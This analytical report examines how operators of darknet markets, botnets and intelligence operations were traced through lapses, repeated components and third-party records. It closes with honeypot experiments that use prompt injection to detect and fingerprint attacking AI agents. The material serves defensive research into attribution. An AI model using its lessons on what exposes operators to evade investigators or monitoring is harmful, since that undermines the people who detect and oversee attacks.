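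US investigators linked Kelihos, a spam botnet, to Peter Levashov, a Russian, after finding that the same internet addresses had connected to both the botnet's infrastructure and personal accounts in his name. Police arrested him in Barcelona in April 2017. Krebs had named Paras Jha as Mirai's author that January, partly because the programming skills that Mirai's author listed on a forum resembled those on Jha's LinkedIn page. Jha and two other men were convicted that year.

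911 S5 rented out the connections of millions of infected home computers. It sold this service openly and automated it on an enormous scale, yet it lasted from 2014 to 2022. Old website registrations helped Krebs link the service to YunHe Wang, a Chinese citizen, about two years before Wang's arrest in May 2024.

GameOver Zeus, the peer-to-peer version of Zeus, is the clearest example of the gap between detecting a botnet and identifying its operators. Pleiades detected it in September 2011, when 39 of the internet provider's customers were infected. Antonakakis and colleagues soon knew of 12 domain names that its command servers in the United States and Britain had used, but none of this identified anyone. Investigators later traced an email address connected with one of the group's servers to a Russian social media account in the name of Evgeniy Bogachev.

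### Lapses and records

In all six cases, something a person did led to the operator's name. Mariposa's operator logged in without protection, and if Peterson is right, Butler did the same when he opened Discord from home. In the other cases, the main link was an account, a registration or a personal detail that also appeared in the operator's ordinary life. Code, machine timing and traffic patterns led investigators to servers and infected devices, but did not by themselves lead to a name in any of these cases.

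The details make this distinction less clear. Software produced Kimwolf's login records, and Peterson could not have connected the server to the Discord accounts without them. The person who logged in had apparently used a VPN, so the connection did not depend on the usual kind of carelessness either. A program would have left the same match, as with Kalla's connection times. But a program would not have needed a Discord account, and the Discord accounts provided the next link, to a house in Ottawa.

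More automation would have removed some of these traces. For example, software that maintained the server could have replaced the two associates who spoke to investigators. But boasting, threatening researchers and filming the attacks were not needed to run the botnet, so automating its operation would not have replaced them, and an operator with more free time might do them more often. Kimwolf's operators also sold attacks, and customers had to hear about the service from someone.

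Identifying a botnet's operator does not guarantee an arrest, and a botnet can survive its operator's arrest. US authorities charged Bogachev and took down GameOver Zeus in 2014, yet ten years later he was still free in Russia despite a $3 million reward. The name of Kimwolf's alleged operator was public in February 2026, and the authorities seized the botnet's servers in March. By the time they unsealed the charges in May, security experts had told Peterson that Kimwolf was attacking again, with its commands now sent through Tor.

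## How intelligence services exposed their own operations

Most people who ran illegal markets and botnets learned operational security as they went along, whereas intelligence services train their officers, give them false identities and write rules for how they travel, meet and communicate. The services' failures help to separate two causes of exposure: individual lapses, in which an officer breaks a rule, and flawed standard procedures, which leave a trace even when every officer follows them. The distinction matters for automation because software would prevent many lapses but would still carry out a flawed procedure.

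### Milan, 2003

On February 17, 2003, CIA operatives surrounded Osama Nasr, an Egyptian imam known as Abu Omar, as he walked to a mosque in Milan, and pushed him into a van. According to a police account reported by the Mail & Guardian, jets then took him to Cairo through American bases in Italy and Germany. The Italian police had been following him as a terrorism suspect and did not know where he had gone. Their investigation gained momentum 14 months later from Nasr's own account. ICIJ's *Anatomy of a rendition* dates the breakthrough to April 2004, when Egypt released him and the police intercepted his telephone calls. His wife said afterwards that he had told her he had been kidnapped in Milan.

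The investigators found the team through its mobile phones. Every phone and SIM card has a unique number, and the network records which cells a phone connects to and which numbers it calls. In a city these records can place a phone to within a few yards, an industry specialist said in the Southeast Missourian's *Purported CIA operatives left a trail of phone calls*. The police searched hundreds of thousands of records and matched the calls to contracts the operatives had signed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Italy Orders Arrest of 13 CIA Operatives*, they traced up to 17 phones and combined the results with card receipts for hotels, restaurants and rental cars. In June 2005 a judge approved 13 of the 19 arrest warrants the prosecutor, Armando Spataro, had requested.

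Former officials blamed the exposure on carelessness. *Sloppy CIA Tradecraft*, by the security specialist Bruce Schneier, quotes a news report in which aides to Porter Goss, a former CIA director, described him as "horrified" by the sloppiness. Some of the evidence fits that explanation. A year and a half after the abduction, another American put a new SIM card into a handset that one of the team had used. The phone still had its old hardware number, so the police could connect its new user with the kidnapping, according to an Italian newspaper report translated by Watching America.

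Other traces came from how the CIA prepared the false identities. Three operatives who checked into the Milan Hilton four days before the abduction carried genuine passports, driving licences and Visa cards in false names, the Sun Journal reported. All three gave the address of the same non-existent company, a post office box in Washington. A list of wanted Americans from the Tribunal of Milan includes two people with that box number. Their Visa cards expired in the same month, and the card numbers differed only in the last two digits. The final digit of a card number is a checksum calculated from the others, so the two account numbers were only two apart. Somebody had probably ordered the cards in a batch, and the officers in Milan could not have changed the numbers by being more careful.

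The frequent-flyer cards and the phones are harder to classify as mistakes. The cards helped prosecutors reconstruct trips that two operatives made in 2003 to Brussels, London, Oslo and other cities. But Schneier was not sure that collecting miles was a mistake, since the two were posing as travelling executives, who do collect them. If the team had used foreign phones and SIM cards, the magistrates might have found the investigation harder, but the local network would still have tracked the phones.

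Most of the names on the contracts were false, so the records were stronger evidence that the team were American operatives than of who each person was. The main exception was Robert Lady, who worked under cover as a consul and had a home in northern Italy. The arrest warrants named him as the coordinator. Italian courts later convicted more than twenty Americans in their absence. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Italy had violated Nasr's rights to liberty, to family life and to protection from torture, according to its press release *The CIA's abduction and extrajudicial transfer to Egypt of the imam Abu Omar* (2016).

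### Dubai, 2010

On January 19, 2010, a team killed Mahmoud al-Mabhouh, a Hamas commander, in his hotel room in Dubai. The death at first looked natural. Once the police suspected murder, they compared records of people who had entered the country shortly before the killing and left shortly afterwards with hotel registers and camera footage. Within about four weeks they published passport photographs and a video of the team's movements, and they eventually named more than two dozen suspects.

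The suspects travelled on British, Irish, French, Australian and German passports. Many of the passports carried the names of real people living in Israel, who could tell reporters they had not been in Dubai. About half of the suspects used prepaid payment cards from a single American bank, and the team routed its calls through numbers in Austria. The British government concluded there were compelling reasons to hold Israel responsible for the misuse of the British passports. Israel has neither confirmed nor denied a role.

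Cameras filmed one man entering a hotel toilet bald and coming out with hair and glasses, which looks like a lapse, or at least poor planning. The cards and the Austrian numbers, however, were standard equipment. Using such a card was weak evidence against any one traveller, but strong evidence against a group who all used them and had all arrived and left around the time of the killing. The officers could not have avoided this pattern by following their instructions more closely.

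### The Hague, 2018

On April 13, 2018, Dutch military intelligence stopped four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, outside the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. They had parked a rental car next to the building, with equipment in the boot for breaking into its wireless network. The Dutch, who had help from British intelligence, expelled the officers the same day and published the evidence in October.

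One of the men was carrying a receipt for a taxi from a street beside a GRU building to a Moscow airport. A laptop contained records of wireless networks it had joined in Brazil, Switzerland and Malaysia, which connected the team with earlier operations. Reusing the laptop was a lapse unless the GRU expected its teams to do so. Keeping the receipt also looks careless, but if the officer needed it to reclaim the fare, he was following an expenses procedure. The team was careful in other respects, and had taken the rubbish from its hotel room.

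The four men held diplomatic passports, two of which had consecutive numbers. The GRU had made the same mistake with passports in false names. In September 2018 the investigative group Bellingcat and the Russian website The Insider examined two men whom Britain accused of poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, and found that their passport numbers were three apart. A third man, whom Montenegro accused of helping to plan a coup, had a passport number close to theirs.

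In 2022 Bellingcat used these ranges again to identify a woman who had spent years in Italy posing as a Peruvian-born jeweller and had befriended officers at a NATO base in Naples. She had bought a one-way ticket to Moscow the day after the first article on the passport numbers appeared. Her cover story had little in common with those of the two men in Salisbury, but the same process had produced all three passports.

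Addresses also repeated. Bellingcat looked up one of the men from The Hague in a leaked Russian vehicle database and found that he had registered his car at the address of a GRU unit in Moscow. A search for that address returned 305 people. The officers had registered the cars in their own names, which linked real people to their employer. They may have treated the registration as ordinary paperwork.

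### One informant, one website

The CIA made a similar mistake with the websites it gave to informants. A Reuters investigation (Schectman and Sharafedin, 2022) describes the one that Gholamreza Hosseini, an Iranian engineer, received in August 2008. It looked like a simple Persian-language page of football news, but when Hosseini typed a password into the search bar, a hidden window opened where he could exchange messages with the agency.

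Two former CIA officials told Reuters that the agency assigned each site to only one informant. A hostile service that caught an informant would therefore learn about only one site. The sites also looked different from one another. Some were about beauty or fitness, one was for Star Wars fans, and another was about the talk show host Johnny Carson. Citizen Lab's *Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct CIA covert communications system* (2022), from a research group at the University of Toronto, reports that the sites were in at least 29 languages.

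The CIA had reused components across these sites, including similar software for loading the messaging window. Anyone who opened the source code of Hosseini's site could see the words "message" and "compose", and a search bar labelled "password". The agency had also often bought hosting space by the dozen from the same companies, so many sites had consecutive IP addresses, in blocks registered to apparently fictitious American firms. Some domain names were also similar, such as Hosseini's iraniangoals.com and another informant's iraniangoalkicks.com.

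An investigator who knew one site could therefore find others by searching stored copies of the web for the same code, which would turn up sites hosted elsewhere, or by checking neighbouring IP addresses, which would turn up sites bought in the same batch. Each site from the batch could then supply new code and new neighbours to search. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab started with Hosseini's site and, using only public records, found a network of 885 sites, which Citizen Lab attributes to the CIA with high confidence. Reuters reported more than 350 sites with the same messaging system. Citizen Lab thought a motivated amateur could have mapped the network while it was online.

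Ciro Santilli later came close to testing this in *CIA 2010 covert communication websites*. Starting from nine sites that Reuters had published, he found a few hundred more that he considers extremely likely to belong to the network. He had the advantage of knowing there was a network to find, and there is no official list to check his results against. But his work makes it harder to believe that only an expert with special access could have followed the links.

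Once a government had found the sites, it could identify the informants by watching who visited them, provided it controlled or could monitor its country's internet connections. Former officials quoted by Yahoo News in 2018 said a double agent had shown Iran the first site. If they were right, Iran used the template only to find the others.

### The cost in lives

Iranian officers arrested Hosseini at Tehran airport in late 2010. He chewed and swallowed a memory card full of secrets before the interrogation began, but his interrogators already seemed to know everything. He spent nearly a decade in prison. He had used the site as the CIA had taught him, and nothing in his account suggests that he broke the rules.

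Citizen Lab cites Yahoo's reporting that the compromise led to the deaths of more than two dozen sources in China in 2011 and 2012, and that Iran executed some informants and imprisoned others. It is uncertain how many of these losses the websites caused. Responsible Statecraft's *The CIA's hypocrisy on 'sources and methods'* (2022) notes that some US officials put much of the blame on Jerry Lee, a former CIA officer who betrayed the agency to China. Of the six imprisoned Iranians whom Schectman and Sharafedin interviewed, only Hosseini said he had used such a site. Another, Mohammad Aghaei, met the CIA at the US consulate in Istanbul, which the agency knew Iran was watching.

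The CIA had better tools for its most valued sources. Three former officers told Reuters that headquarters built these communication tools individually, to fit into each person's life. The mass-produced sites were for people whom the agency had not fully vetted or who had limited access to secrets. Mass production saved money but put these informants at risk. One former official described such a source as "not worth the investment of advanced tradecraft".

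### How a one-time pad works

Repetition allowed the American Venona project to break a Soviet cipher that is secure when used correctly. Soviet diplomats, trade officials and spies in the United States sent many of their reports to Moscow as enciphered telegrams over commercial lines. The US Army had been collecting copies since 1939 and began a serious attempt to read them in February 1943.

Cecil Phillips, one of the codebreakers, explains the cipher in *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996). A clerk replaced each word or common phrase with a four-digit number from a codebook, then added digits from a one-time pad, a booklet of random digits whose only other copy should have been in Moscow. The addition ignored carrying, so 7 plus 5 gave 2. The recipient subtracted the same digits and looked up the result in the codebook.

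If the pad's digits are random and nobody uses them twice, the telegram could equally well encode any message of that length. Without the pad, a spy who steals the codebook still learns nothing from the telegram. The clerk's skill matters little as long as the clerk uses each page once and in order.

Two messages that use the same page lose this protection. Call the code numbers of the messages A and B, and the pad's digits K. The telegrams contain

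A + K and B + K

and subtracting one from the other gives A − B. The pad has disappeared. Suppose that A is 3120, B is 3958 and K is 7485. Without carrying, the telegrams read 0505 and 0333. Their difference, taken digit by digit in the same way, is 0272, which is also the difference between 3120 and 3958. An analyst who correctly guesses one code number can now calculate the other, and can test the guess by whether the second message makes sense.

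### What the printers repeated

For a few months in early 1942, the KGB's cryptographic centre printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages, each containing 60 five-digit groups, and bound them into other pads, often with different page numbers. Two offices could then use the same page without knowing it.

Historians at the US National Security Agency (NSA) disagree about why the Soviet Union duplicated one-time pad pages. Phillips calls the reason unknown but notes that the country was under great strain. Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*, a short NSA history, attributes the duplication to the German advance on Moscow and says the producers sent the copies to distant users to limit the damage. If so, someone knowingly took the risk. The clerks did not know, according to Benson (1995), who wrote the agency's detailed history of Venona with Phillips's help.

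The codebreakers found the first duplicates in trade messages, which made up more than half of the collection and mostly concerned American supplies for the Soviet war effort. In October 1943 they used punched-card machines to compare the first and last five groups in 10,000 of these messages, and found pairs that had apparently been enciphered with the same page of digits. Standard openings helped because similar beginnings enciphered with the same digits produce regularities that would not occur by chance.

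Seven of the first matches were long. Two analysts examined the messages sent before and after those seven and found that many of these messages also matched. Clerks used the pages of a pad in order, so if one page had a duplicate in another pad, the next page often did too.

The analysts found the link to the spies in November 1944. On May 1 of that year, KGB clerks had begun to mark the starting point of their messages in a new way, and the analysts worked out that the marker was a group of digits copied from the pad without encipherment. Two messages with the same group in the right position had used the same page. The analysts used this to find hundreds of KGB pages that duplicated pages used for trade, so a telegram about machine parts could help them expose one about an agent.

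Benson and Warner think Moscow may have ordered the new marker to satisfy senior officials, after a White House aide apparently told Soviet contacts that the Americans were close to breaking a Soviet code. If so, Moscow's order was meant to improve security but weakened it in every office that obeyed.

### What the codebreakers could read

Even with the duplicates, analysts had to reconstruct codebooks they had never seen. Meredith Gardner, the project's main translator, first read parts of KGB messages in 1946, and the work continued until 1980. It produced about 3,000 translations, many of them partial. According to NSA's *Venona Story*, analysts could read 1.8% of the KGB messages sent from New York to Moscow in 1942, 15% of those from 1943 and 49% of those from 1944. They could read only 1.5% of the Washington messages from 1945.

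The KGB used cover names, so reading a message did not always identify the people in it. The FBI had to compare details in the messages with its files and investigate further. For example, the messages mentioned that the wife of an agent called LIBERAL was named Ethel, and in 1950 the FBI identified the couple as Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. Other messages led to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed on secrets of the atomic bomb. Careless cover names sometimes helped, such as FROST ("moroz" in Russian) for the agent Boris Moros, but better ones would not have made the pads secure.

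The Soviets probably learned of the flaw from two of their own agents: Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer, and William Weisband, who worked with the codebreakers. By then, Soviet offices had used most of the duplicate pages. The Soviets could not take back the old telegrams, just as AlphaBay's founder could not take back the welcome emails containing his address.

### Obedience as the source of the signature

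The CIA websites and the Soviet pads are the closest historical parallels to automation, because the people involved left a signature by following their instructions exactly. Hosseini logged in correctly, and the clerks turned their pages in order. Software that never made a mistake would have left the same signatures. It would have made a much bigger difference in The Hague, because a program would not have kept taxi receipts, and some difference in Milan, because it could have enforced a rule against reusing handsets.

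Both services had also tried to keep one discovery from leading to others. The CIA gave each informant a separate site, and Moscow gave its offices separate pads. But each service made these in a central workshop, which left links between them. This supports Ngo's side of the disagreement with Wijk about independent cells of AI agents. Cells that never communicate can still expose one another if their tools came from the same source, which is how one discovery can expose an operator's entire operation in the linking model described earlier.

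A flawed template can also go unnoticed for years because every part seems to work, whereas a person who loses a phone or forgets a rule has a chance of noticing the mistake. Most of the websites that Citizen Lab found were active at some time between 2004 and 2013, and the CIA did not fully understand that the system was compromised until 2013, after many informants had disappeared. The duplicate pages appeared in messages from mid-1942 until June 1948.

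These cases are only partly comparable to AI agents. Neither system chose its own actions, and in both cases people decided to repeat the same methods. Mass-produced websites are more like a hundred copies of one script than a hundred AI agents working out their own steps. The cases are most relevant to an operator who gives many agents the same harness, accounts or servers, whatever the agents then do with them.

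### Whether variation could be automated too

A defender of the protection argument can reply that repetition was a choice. The CIA could have built every site differently, and the Soviet printers could have made every page new. The cost of skilled labour apparently stopped the CIA, and cheap software labour would remove that obstacle. On this view, the cases are evidence against bad templates but provide little evidence about automation.

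Venona supports this reply. A one-time pad produces variation mechanically, and it worked wherever the printers had not duplicated pages. After 37 years, some of the world's best codebreakers still could not read certain passages. The system failed because the printers took a shortcut, and a program that checked each new page against the old ones would have caught the duplicates.

But the pads varied only the content of the telegrams and did not hide how many each office sent. The NSA later estimated that in 1940 the GRU in New York had sent 992 messages and the KGB 335, although it could read none of them. The CIA's sites had a similar weakness. Their designers had varied the subject, language and appearance, which a casual visitor would notice, but not the code and the addresses, which Marczak compared. To vary the right things, an operator has to anticipate what an investigator will look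 at, possibly years later and with records the operator has never seen.

In botnets, the variation really was automatic. Domain generation algorithms kept changing the domain names that bots looked up, but Antonakakis and colleagues could still group the infected machines by their failed lookups, because machines running the same algorithm produced similar patterns of them.

No operator in these cases automatically varied everything an investigator might compare. The nearest equivalent is the set of tools the CIA built by hand for its best sources, but how well they worked is not public. They may have kept their users safe or failed in ways that neither side has had reason to reveal.

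## Who is missing from the case records

The CIA's hand-built tools for its best sources are only one gap in the public record. Investigators, prosecutors and journalists can describe an operation only after somebody has exposed it. Operations that nobody noticed, or that nobody traced to a person, leave no court filings. The cases available for study therefore differ systematically from the full set of operations, a problem known as selection bias.

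According to a security research team cited by CPO Magazine, darknet market administrators "often make some sort of simple mistake" in managing their multiple accounts. Most of the known cases fit that description, but they would fit it just as well if most operators were careful and most of the careful ones had not been caught.

### Half the operators, a tenth of the arrests

Suppose that 1,000 people run illegal markets, half of them careful and half careless, and that the police arrest 4% of the careful ones and 36% of the careless ones. Careful operators are half the population but only 20 of the 200 people arrested, so someone who read every case file might conclude that they are rare. The other 480 careful operators are still free, along with 320 careless ones.

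A small sample can miss careful operators entirely. If a tenth of arrested operators were careful, six cases picked at random would include none of them 53% of the time (0.9^6). In all six botnet cases described earlier, something a person did led to the operator's name. Even if all of those actions were careless, that result would be unsurprising if half of all operators were careful but were arrested much less often than the rest.

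It is also hard to tell from the case files who remains free. If 9% of 500 careless operators and 1% of 500 careful ones were arrested, a tenth of those arrested would be careful, and 455 careless and 495 careful operators would remain at large. Arrest rates of 90% and 10% would produce the same mix of files but leave only 50 careless operators and 450 careful ones at large. If careful operators were a tenth of the population, the same mix would mean that care made no difference to the risk of arrest. Similarly, a shortage of highly automated operations in the files could mean that automation protects operators, or that few operators had automated much.

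We also can't assume that everyone still free is careful. Cazes and Ulbricht had both made careless mistakes, but they remained free until investigators noticed those mistakes. To measure how much a mistake raises the risk of being caught, we would need to know how many free operators have made the same one.

### How darknet markets ended

Darknet markets are a good place to look for the missing operators because owners have to make their markets known to customers. Researchers can therefore list the markets that opened, including those whose owners the police never found. *Drugs and the darknet* (2017), by the EU's drugs agency (EMCDDA) and its police agency (Europol), covers 103 markets that opened from 2010 onwards, 89 of which had closed. In *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019), ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues used bitcoin payments to follow 31 major markets,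 24 of which had closed. In *Dark Ending*, Wang, Arief and Hernandez-Castro list 21 major markets that closed between 2019 and 2022.

| Study | Markets closed | Owners stole the deposits | Owners retired | Police action | Hacked, other or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMCDDA and Europol | 89 | 31 | 24 | 14 | 20 |
| ElBahrawy and colleagues | 24 | 12 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | 21 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

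The first two samples overlap, so the rows cannot be added. In each row, owners closed most of the markets themselves, by theft (an "exit scam") or by retiring. Police action accounts for 16% of closures in the first row, 38% in the second and 24% in the third. The second and third samples contain only major markets, which the police have more reason to pursue.

Even the figure of 14 police closures overstates the number of independent successes. One operation, Onymous, closed nine markets, including Silk Road 2.0. If a single technique or a shared weakness led the police to several of them, those closures are closer to one success than to nine. Public evidence does not establish whether that happened.

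The 103 markets in the first sample had been open for an average of 8.5 months, and 78 of them lasted no more than a year. The 14 that were still running had already been open for an average of 18 months, so the closed markets had lasted an average of about seven months. Silk Road, Silk Road 2.0, AlphaBay and Hansa all lasted more than a year. The best-documented cases therefore come from unusually long-lived markets, where operators had more time to make mistakes and investigators had more time to find them.

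An owner who leaves early limits both risks. White House Market announced its retirement in 2021, stopped taking orders and let its sellers finish the ones they had. Empire Market's operators vanished in 2020 with about $30 million. Wang and colleagues studied weekly data on six markets and concluded that a market is most likely to close when it is most visible, under attack or growing quickly. CyberInsider's *Largest Western Darknet Market Abacus Vanishes in Suspected Exit Scam* reports that in 2025 Abacus had its best month, with sales of $6.3 million, just after the police closed Archetyp, and then disappeared. Its operators may have decided to take the money before the extra attention led to their arrest.

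### Why a closure is not an escape

These counts classify markets, so they don't show whether police identified the people who ran them. Incognito would probably count as a theft by its owner, Lin, but a US court later sentenced him to 30 years. By contrast, police seized the servers of Hydra, a Russian-language market, and about €23 million in bitcoin in April 2022, but had found it difficult to identify who ran it.

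The owners of some markets seem to have got away so far. CyberInsider notes that the closures of Evolution, Agora and White House Market led to no public arrests. *How darknet market users learned to worry more and love PGP* (2022) also lists no arrests for Agora or for Andromeda, a smaller market. The lack of public arrests is weaker evidence than it sounds, because police may have identified someone they can't reach, or may still be building a case.

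The cause of a closure is sometimes a guess. TRM Labs' *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam Amid Increasingly Unstable Western Darknet Marketplace* says that Abacus probably closed because of theft, but that police may have seized the site covertly, as Dutch police did with Hansa. Wang and colleagues classified Monopoly Market as closed by police because the operator of a directory of such sites said that the authorities had taken the market's servers, although no agency had confirmed this.

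Counting markets can also make operators look safer than they are, because one operator can run several markets and outsiders may never learn that they had the same owner. If someone closes four markets and keeps the customers' money, then is caught by the police while running a fifth, the tally shows four escapes and one police success, even though the only operator involved is in prison.

Trade on these markets recovers quickly. After the closures that ElBahrawy and colleagues studied, total sales returned to their previous level in nine days on average, with a median of three. In *A distributed resilience among darknet markets?*, Dittus (2017) found that sales returned to earlier levels less than a month after the AlphaBay and Hansa takedowns of July 2017. The estimate comes from buyers' reviews, which often appear days or weeks after a sale, so the exact timing is uncertain. In *Online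 Illegal Cryptomarkets*, a wider review of the research, Haynie and Duxbury (2024) conclude that closing several markets at once mostly moves the trade elsewhere.

This recovery only weakly supports the protection argument, because customers can find a new market whether or not the old one's operators are in prison. It can even help investigators who control the market they move to, as the police did at Hansa. On average, about two thirds of the users who moved after a closure chose the same new market, according to ElBahrawy and colleagues.

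### Hacking groups and the time to discovery

There is no comparable list for botnets and state hacking groups, and there seems to be no published count of how many still have unnamed operators. Such a count would be hard to make because botnet operators need not advertise. Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as one botnet, since a botnet's code may descend from another's, as Kimwolf's did from Mirai's. Half of the domain-generation algorithms found in the Pleiades experiment matched no known malware, which hints at how much goes unrecorded.

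Security companies sort intrusions into clusters of linked activity, often without knowing who is responsible. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, which Google owns, is based on the company's 2025 investigations. It classes 41% of the clusters Mandiant observed as financially motivated and 16% as espionage. A cluster can have a motive and a label such as UNC6201 even if no one has named a person behind it.

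Mandiant measures how long intruders go unnoticed. In 2025 the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false identities. Victims first found the evidence themselves in 52% of cases and heard from an outside party, such as the police or a security company, in 34%. In the remaining 14% the attacker told them, usually to demand money. In ransomware cases the attacker told the victim 44% of the time, so much of what looks like fast detection is attackers revealing themselves to extort money.

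Selection bias affects these figures too, because Mandiant can investigate only intrusions that somebody has discovered. Suppose defenders eventually discover 60 of every 100 intrusions, and half of those 60 within 14 days. Then 70 of the 100 would still be undiscovered after two weeks, and the true median time to discovery would be much longer than 14 days.

Evidence is also missing from known cases. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders a hidden way back into a network, lasted 393 days on average before discovery. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. At those organisations, by the time an average intrusion of this kind is discovered, the logs from its first ten months are gone, including those that would show how the intruder got in. This weakens the exposure argument, which relies on every action leaving a trace that lasts until the investigation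 begins.

Mandiant gives two explanations for the median's rise from 11 days to 14. In *M-Trends 2026*, its vice president for consulting, Kutscher (2026), attributes the rise to attackers' growing skill at evading defences. The main report attributes it to the number of espionage and North Korean cases. If the second explanation is right, the median could have risen even if no kind of intrusion became harder to detect. Neither explanation depends on AI, and Mandiant thinks human and systemic failures still caused the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025. Its figures are best read as a baseline for intrusions that people ran with conventional software.

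### Counting attacks that used AI

The broadest public list of attacks involving AI is *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), which the security writer Daniel Miessler built to find out how much attackers use AI. It held 289 published cases from January 2023 to November 17, 2026. AI assisted a human in 197 of them, for example by cloning a voice for a fraudulent call. AI ran part of the attack in another 67 and ran the attack on its own in 25.

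AI carried out attack work in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 (16%) and 79 of the 177 from 2026 (45%). A general increase in reporting could explain the growing totals, but it would not by itself raise the percentage. The percentage could have risen partly because security companies and journalists are more likely to write up an attack that an AI ran.

*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) counts published reports, which show "what got noticed and written up", rather than attacks. Miessler says the list has certainly missed some cases and got others wrong. Only 57 of its 289 entries are backed by two or more independent publishers.

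The list contains 146 cases graded as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. A confirmed case needs a statement from the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator, with evidence such as the provider's records or recovered prompts. Attackers who use commercial models are more likely to leave such evidence than those who run models privately. If most confirmed cases involve commercial models, that could reflect how investigators obtain proof more than which models attackers prefer.

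A more basic problem is that an attack is recorded as AI-run only if somebody recognises the AI. If an agent broke into a company and left no sign of a language model, investigators would record an ordinary intrusion, if they noticed one at all. The 25 cases therefore probably make AI-run attacks look easier to recognise than they are. They can show how some of these attacks were discovered, but not what fraction were.

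Recognising a tool may not identify the attacker either. Miessler's companion index covers 154 openly available harnesses built for attacking computer systems, and 26 groups have between them used 14 of these in real operations. Finding one on a victim's network would help investigators understand the attack, but several groups might use the same harness.

### Sorting the cases by their first trace

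The table below sorts the darknet, botnet and intelligence cases by the first published trace that led to a person or, for the intelligence services, to a team or network. A human lapse is something a basic rule of opsec would have forbidden. A repeated component is a key, template or series of numbers that appeared in more than one place. A third-party record comes from ordinary dealings with a company or public authority. Infiltration means the use of an informant or undercover officer. A question mark marks a case that fits another row almost as well.

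| First identifying trace | Darknet markets | Botnets | Intelligence services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lapse | Silk Road, AlphaBay (?), Hansa | Mariposa, Mirai, GameOver Zeus (?) | None |
| Repeated component | Wall Street Market: Frost (?) | None | Russian passport numbers, Venona |
| Third-party record | Silk Road 2.0 (?), Wall Street Market: Kalla, Incognito (?) | Kelihos (?), 911 S5 (?), Kimwolf (?) | Milan (?), Dubai (?) |
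| Infiltration | None | None | CIA websites (?) |
| None of these | Wall Street Market: Lousee (software fault) | None | None |

Archetyp and the Russian team in The Hague are absent because nobody has published the first clue in either case. Fox8 is absent because nobody has named its operator. Kimwolf is included, but its entry is based on allegations that no court has tested.

The totals depend heavily on how one classifies the doubtful cases. Lin's domain registration is a third-party record because the registrar kept it, but it could also count as a human lapse because he used his own details. Silk Road 2.0, Kelihos, 911 S5, Kimwolf and Frost's reused key could also count as lapses, while AlphaBay and GameOver Zeus could move from lapses to third-party records. Depending on these choices, human lapses account for between four and twelve of the 19 cases.

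This table can support claims that need only one good example. Kalla's connection times and the duplicated Soviet pads refute the idea that only careless people get caught. The table cannot show how common each route is among all operations, or how many of these operators would have escaped if they had automated more of their work.

None of the five cases in the intelligence column involves a lapse. This may reflect training, which should prevent lapses more reliably than it prevents records or shared components. But if the six lapses were distributed at random among the 19 cases, there would still be about an 11% chance that none fell in the intelligence column. Intelligence services also have good reason to keep their less famous failures secret.

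A fairer test would start with a list of operations compiled regardless of how they ended, such as EMCDDA and Europol's list of 103 markets. Researchers could search the old forum posts of Evolution and Agora for reused nicknames and email addresses as thoroughly as investigators searched for early mentions of Silk Road. If such lapses were just as common there, they would explain little about who gets caught.

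## Experiments that try to identify attacking AI agents

In an experiment, researchers launch the attacks themselves and know which software carried out each one, so they can count every miss and every misidentification. Case records can't show how often investigators miss an attacker, because nobody knows how many attackers there were. However, researchers also choose the agents, their tasks and the target in an experiment, and real attackers may choose differently.

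Most of these experiments use honeypots, which are decoy computers or services with no legitimate use, so any contact with them is suspicious. This removes much of the base-rate problem, since no ordinary customers can trigger false alarms. But simple scripts constantly attack honeypots, so finding the few AI agents among them is still hard.

### The honeypot of 2024

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) investigated whether AI agents were already attacking computers on the internet. They set up poorly protected decoy servers at ten addresses in various countries and had them listed on search engines popular with hackers. Visitors logged in through SSH, a standard way of controlling a computer remotely.

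To tell agents from scripts, Reworr and Volkov hid messages for language models in the servers' replies, a technique called prompt injection. One message described a secret command that needed the name of the first US president. A script would ignore this, but a language model or a person might answer, so the researchers also measured response time. In their own tests, agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Speed alone would not have identified agents, because most ordinary bots were just as fast.

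In about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 interactions, of which eight came from potential AI agents. The researchers thought one of the eight was probably a person, because the visitor often took more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr's own account, *Hunting for AI Hackers*, gives a slightly earlier count of seven potential agents, which answered a hidden message but did not pass the speed test, and one confirmed agent, which passed both tests. By December 2025 the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. Ten of the 14 potential-agent attempts came from just three internet addresses, so there were probably fewer than 14 attackers.

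The counts are hard to interpret because nobody knew which visitors were AI agents. If the test had wrongly flagged one interaction in a million, it would have produced about eight false detections, as many as the researchers found. It would also have missed any agent that ignored the hidden messages. The deployment had the same limitation as the case records, and researchers had to launch the attacks themselves to overcome it.

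### Making the agent answer

In experiments with 15 language models, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (*Say Shibboleth*, 2026) tried to identify both the model behind an attack and its harness, the program that runs the model's commands. In one real campaign, investigators learned both from files that the attacker had left exposed, but a defender usually sees much less. In these experiments, the defender saw only the requests that reached a decoy and the commands that the agent ran on it. The defender could not see the agent's instructions, its reasoning or the attacker's computer.

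The researchers used prompt injection to ask five recent models to identify themselves, but in 30 attacks no agent gave its own model's name. The agents replied 27 times, with blanks, placeholders or a false name that the message had suggested. The 2024 honeypot only had to detect that a language model was present, and these replies might have been enough for that.

The alternative was to withhold access until the agent named its model. One decoy imitated a server holding the keys for installing software at electrical substations. It used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and would not open a session until the visitor stated which model it was running. The same five models gave their own names in 14 of 15 attacks on this decoy.

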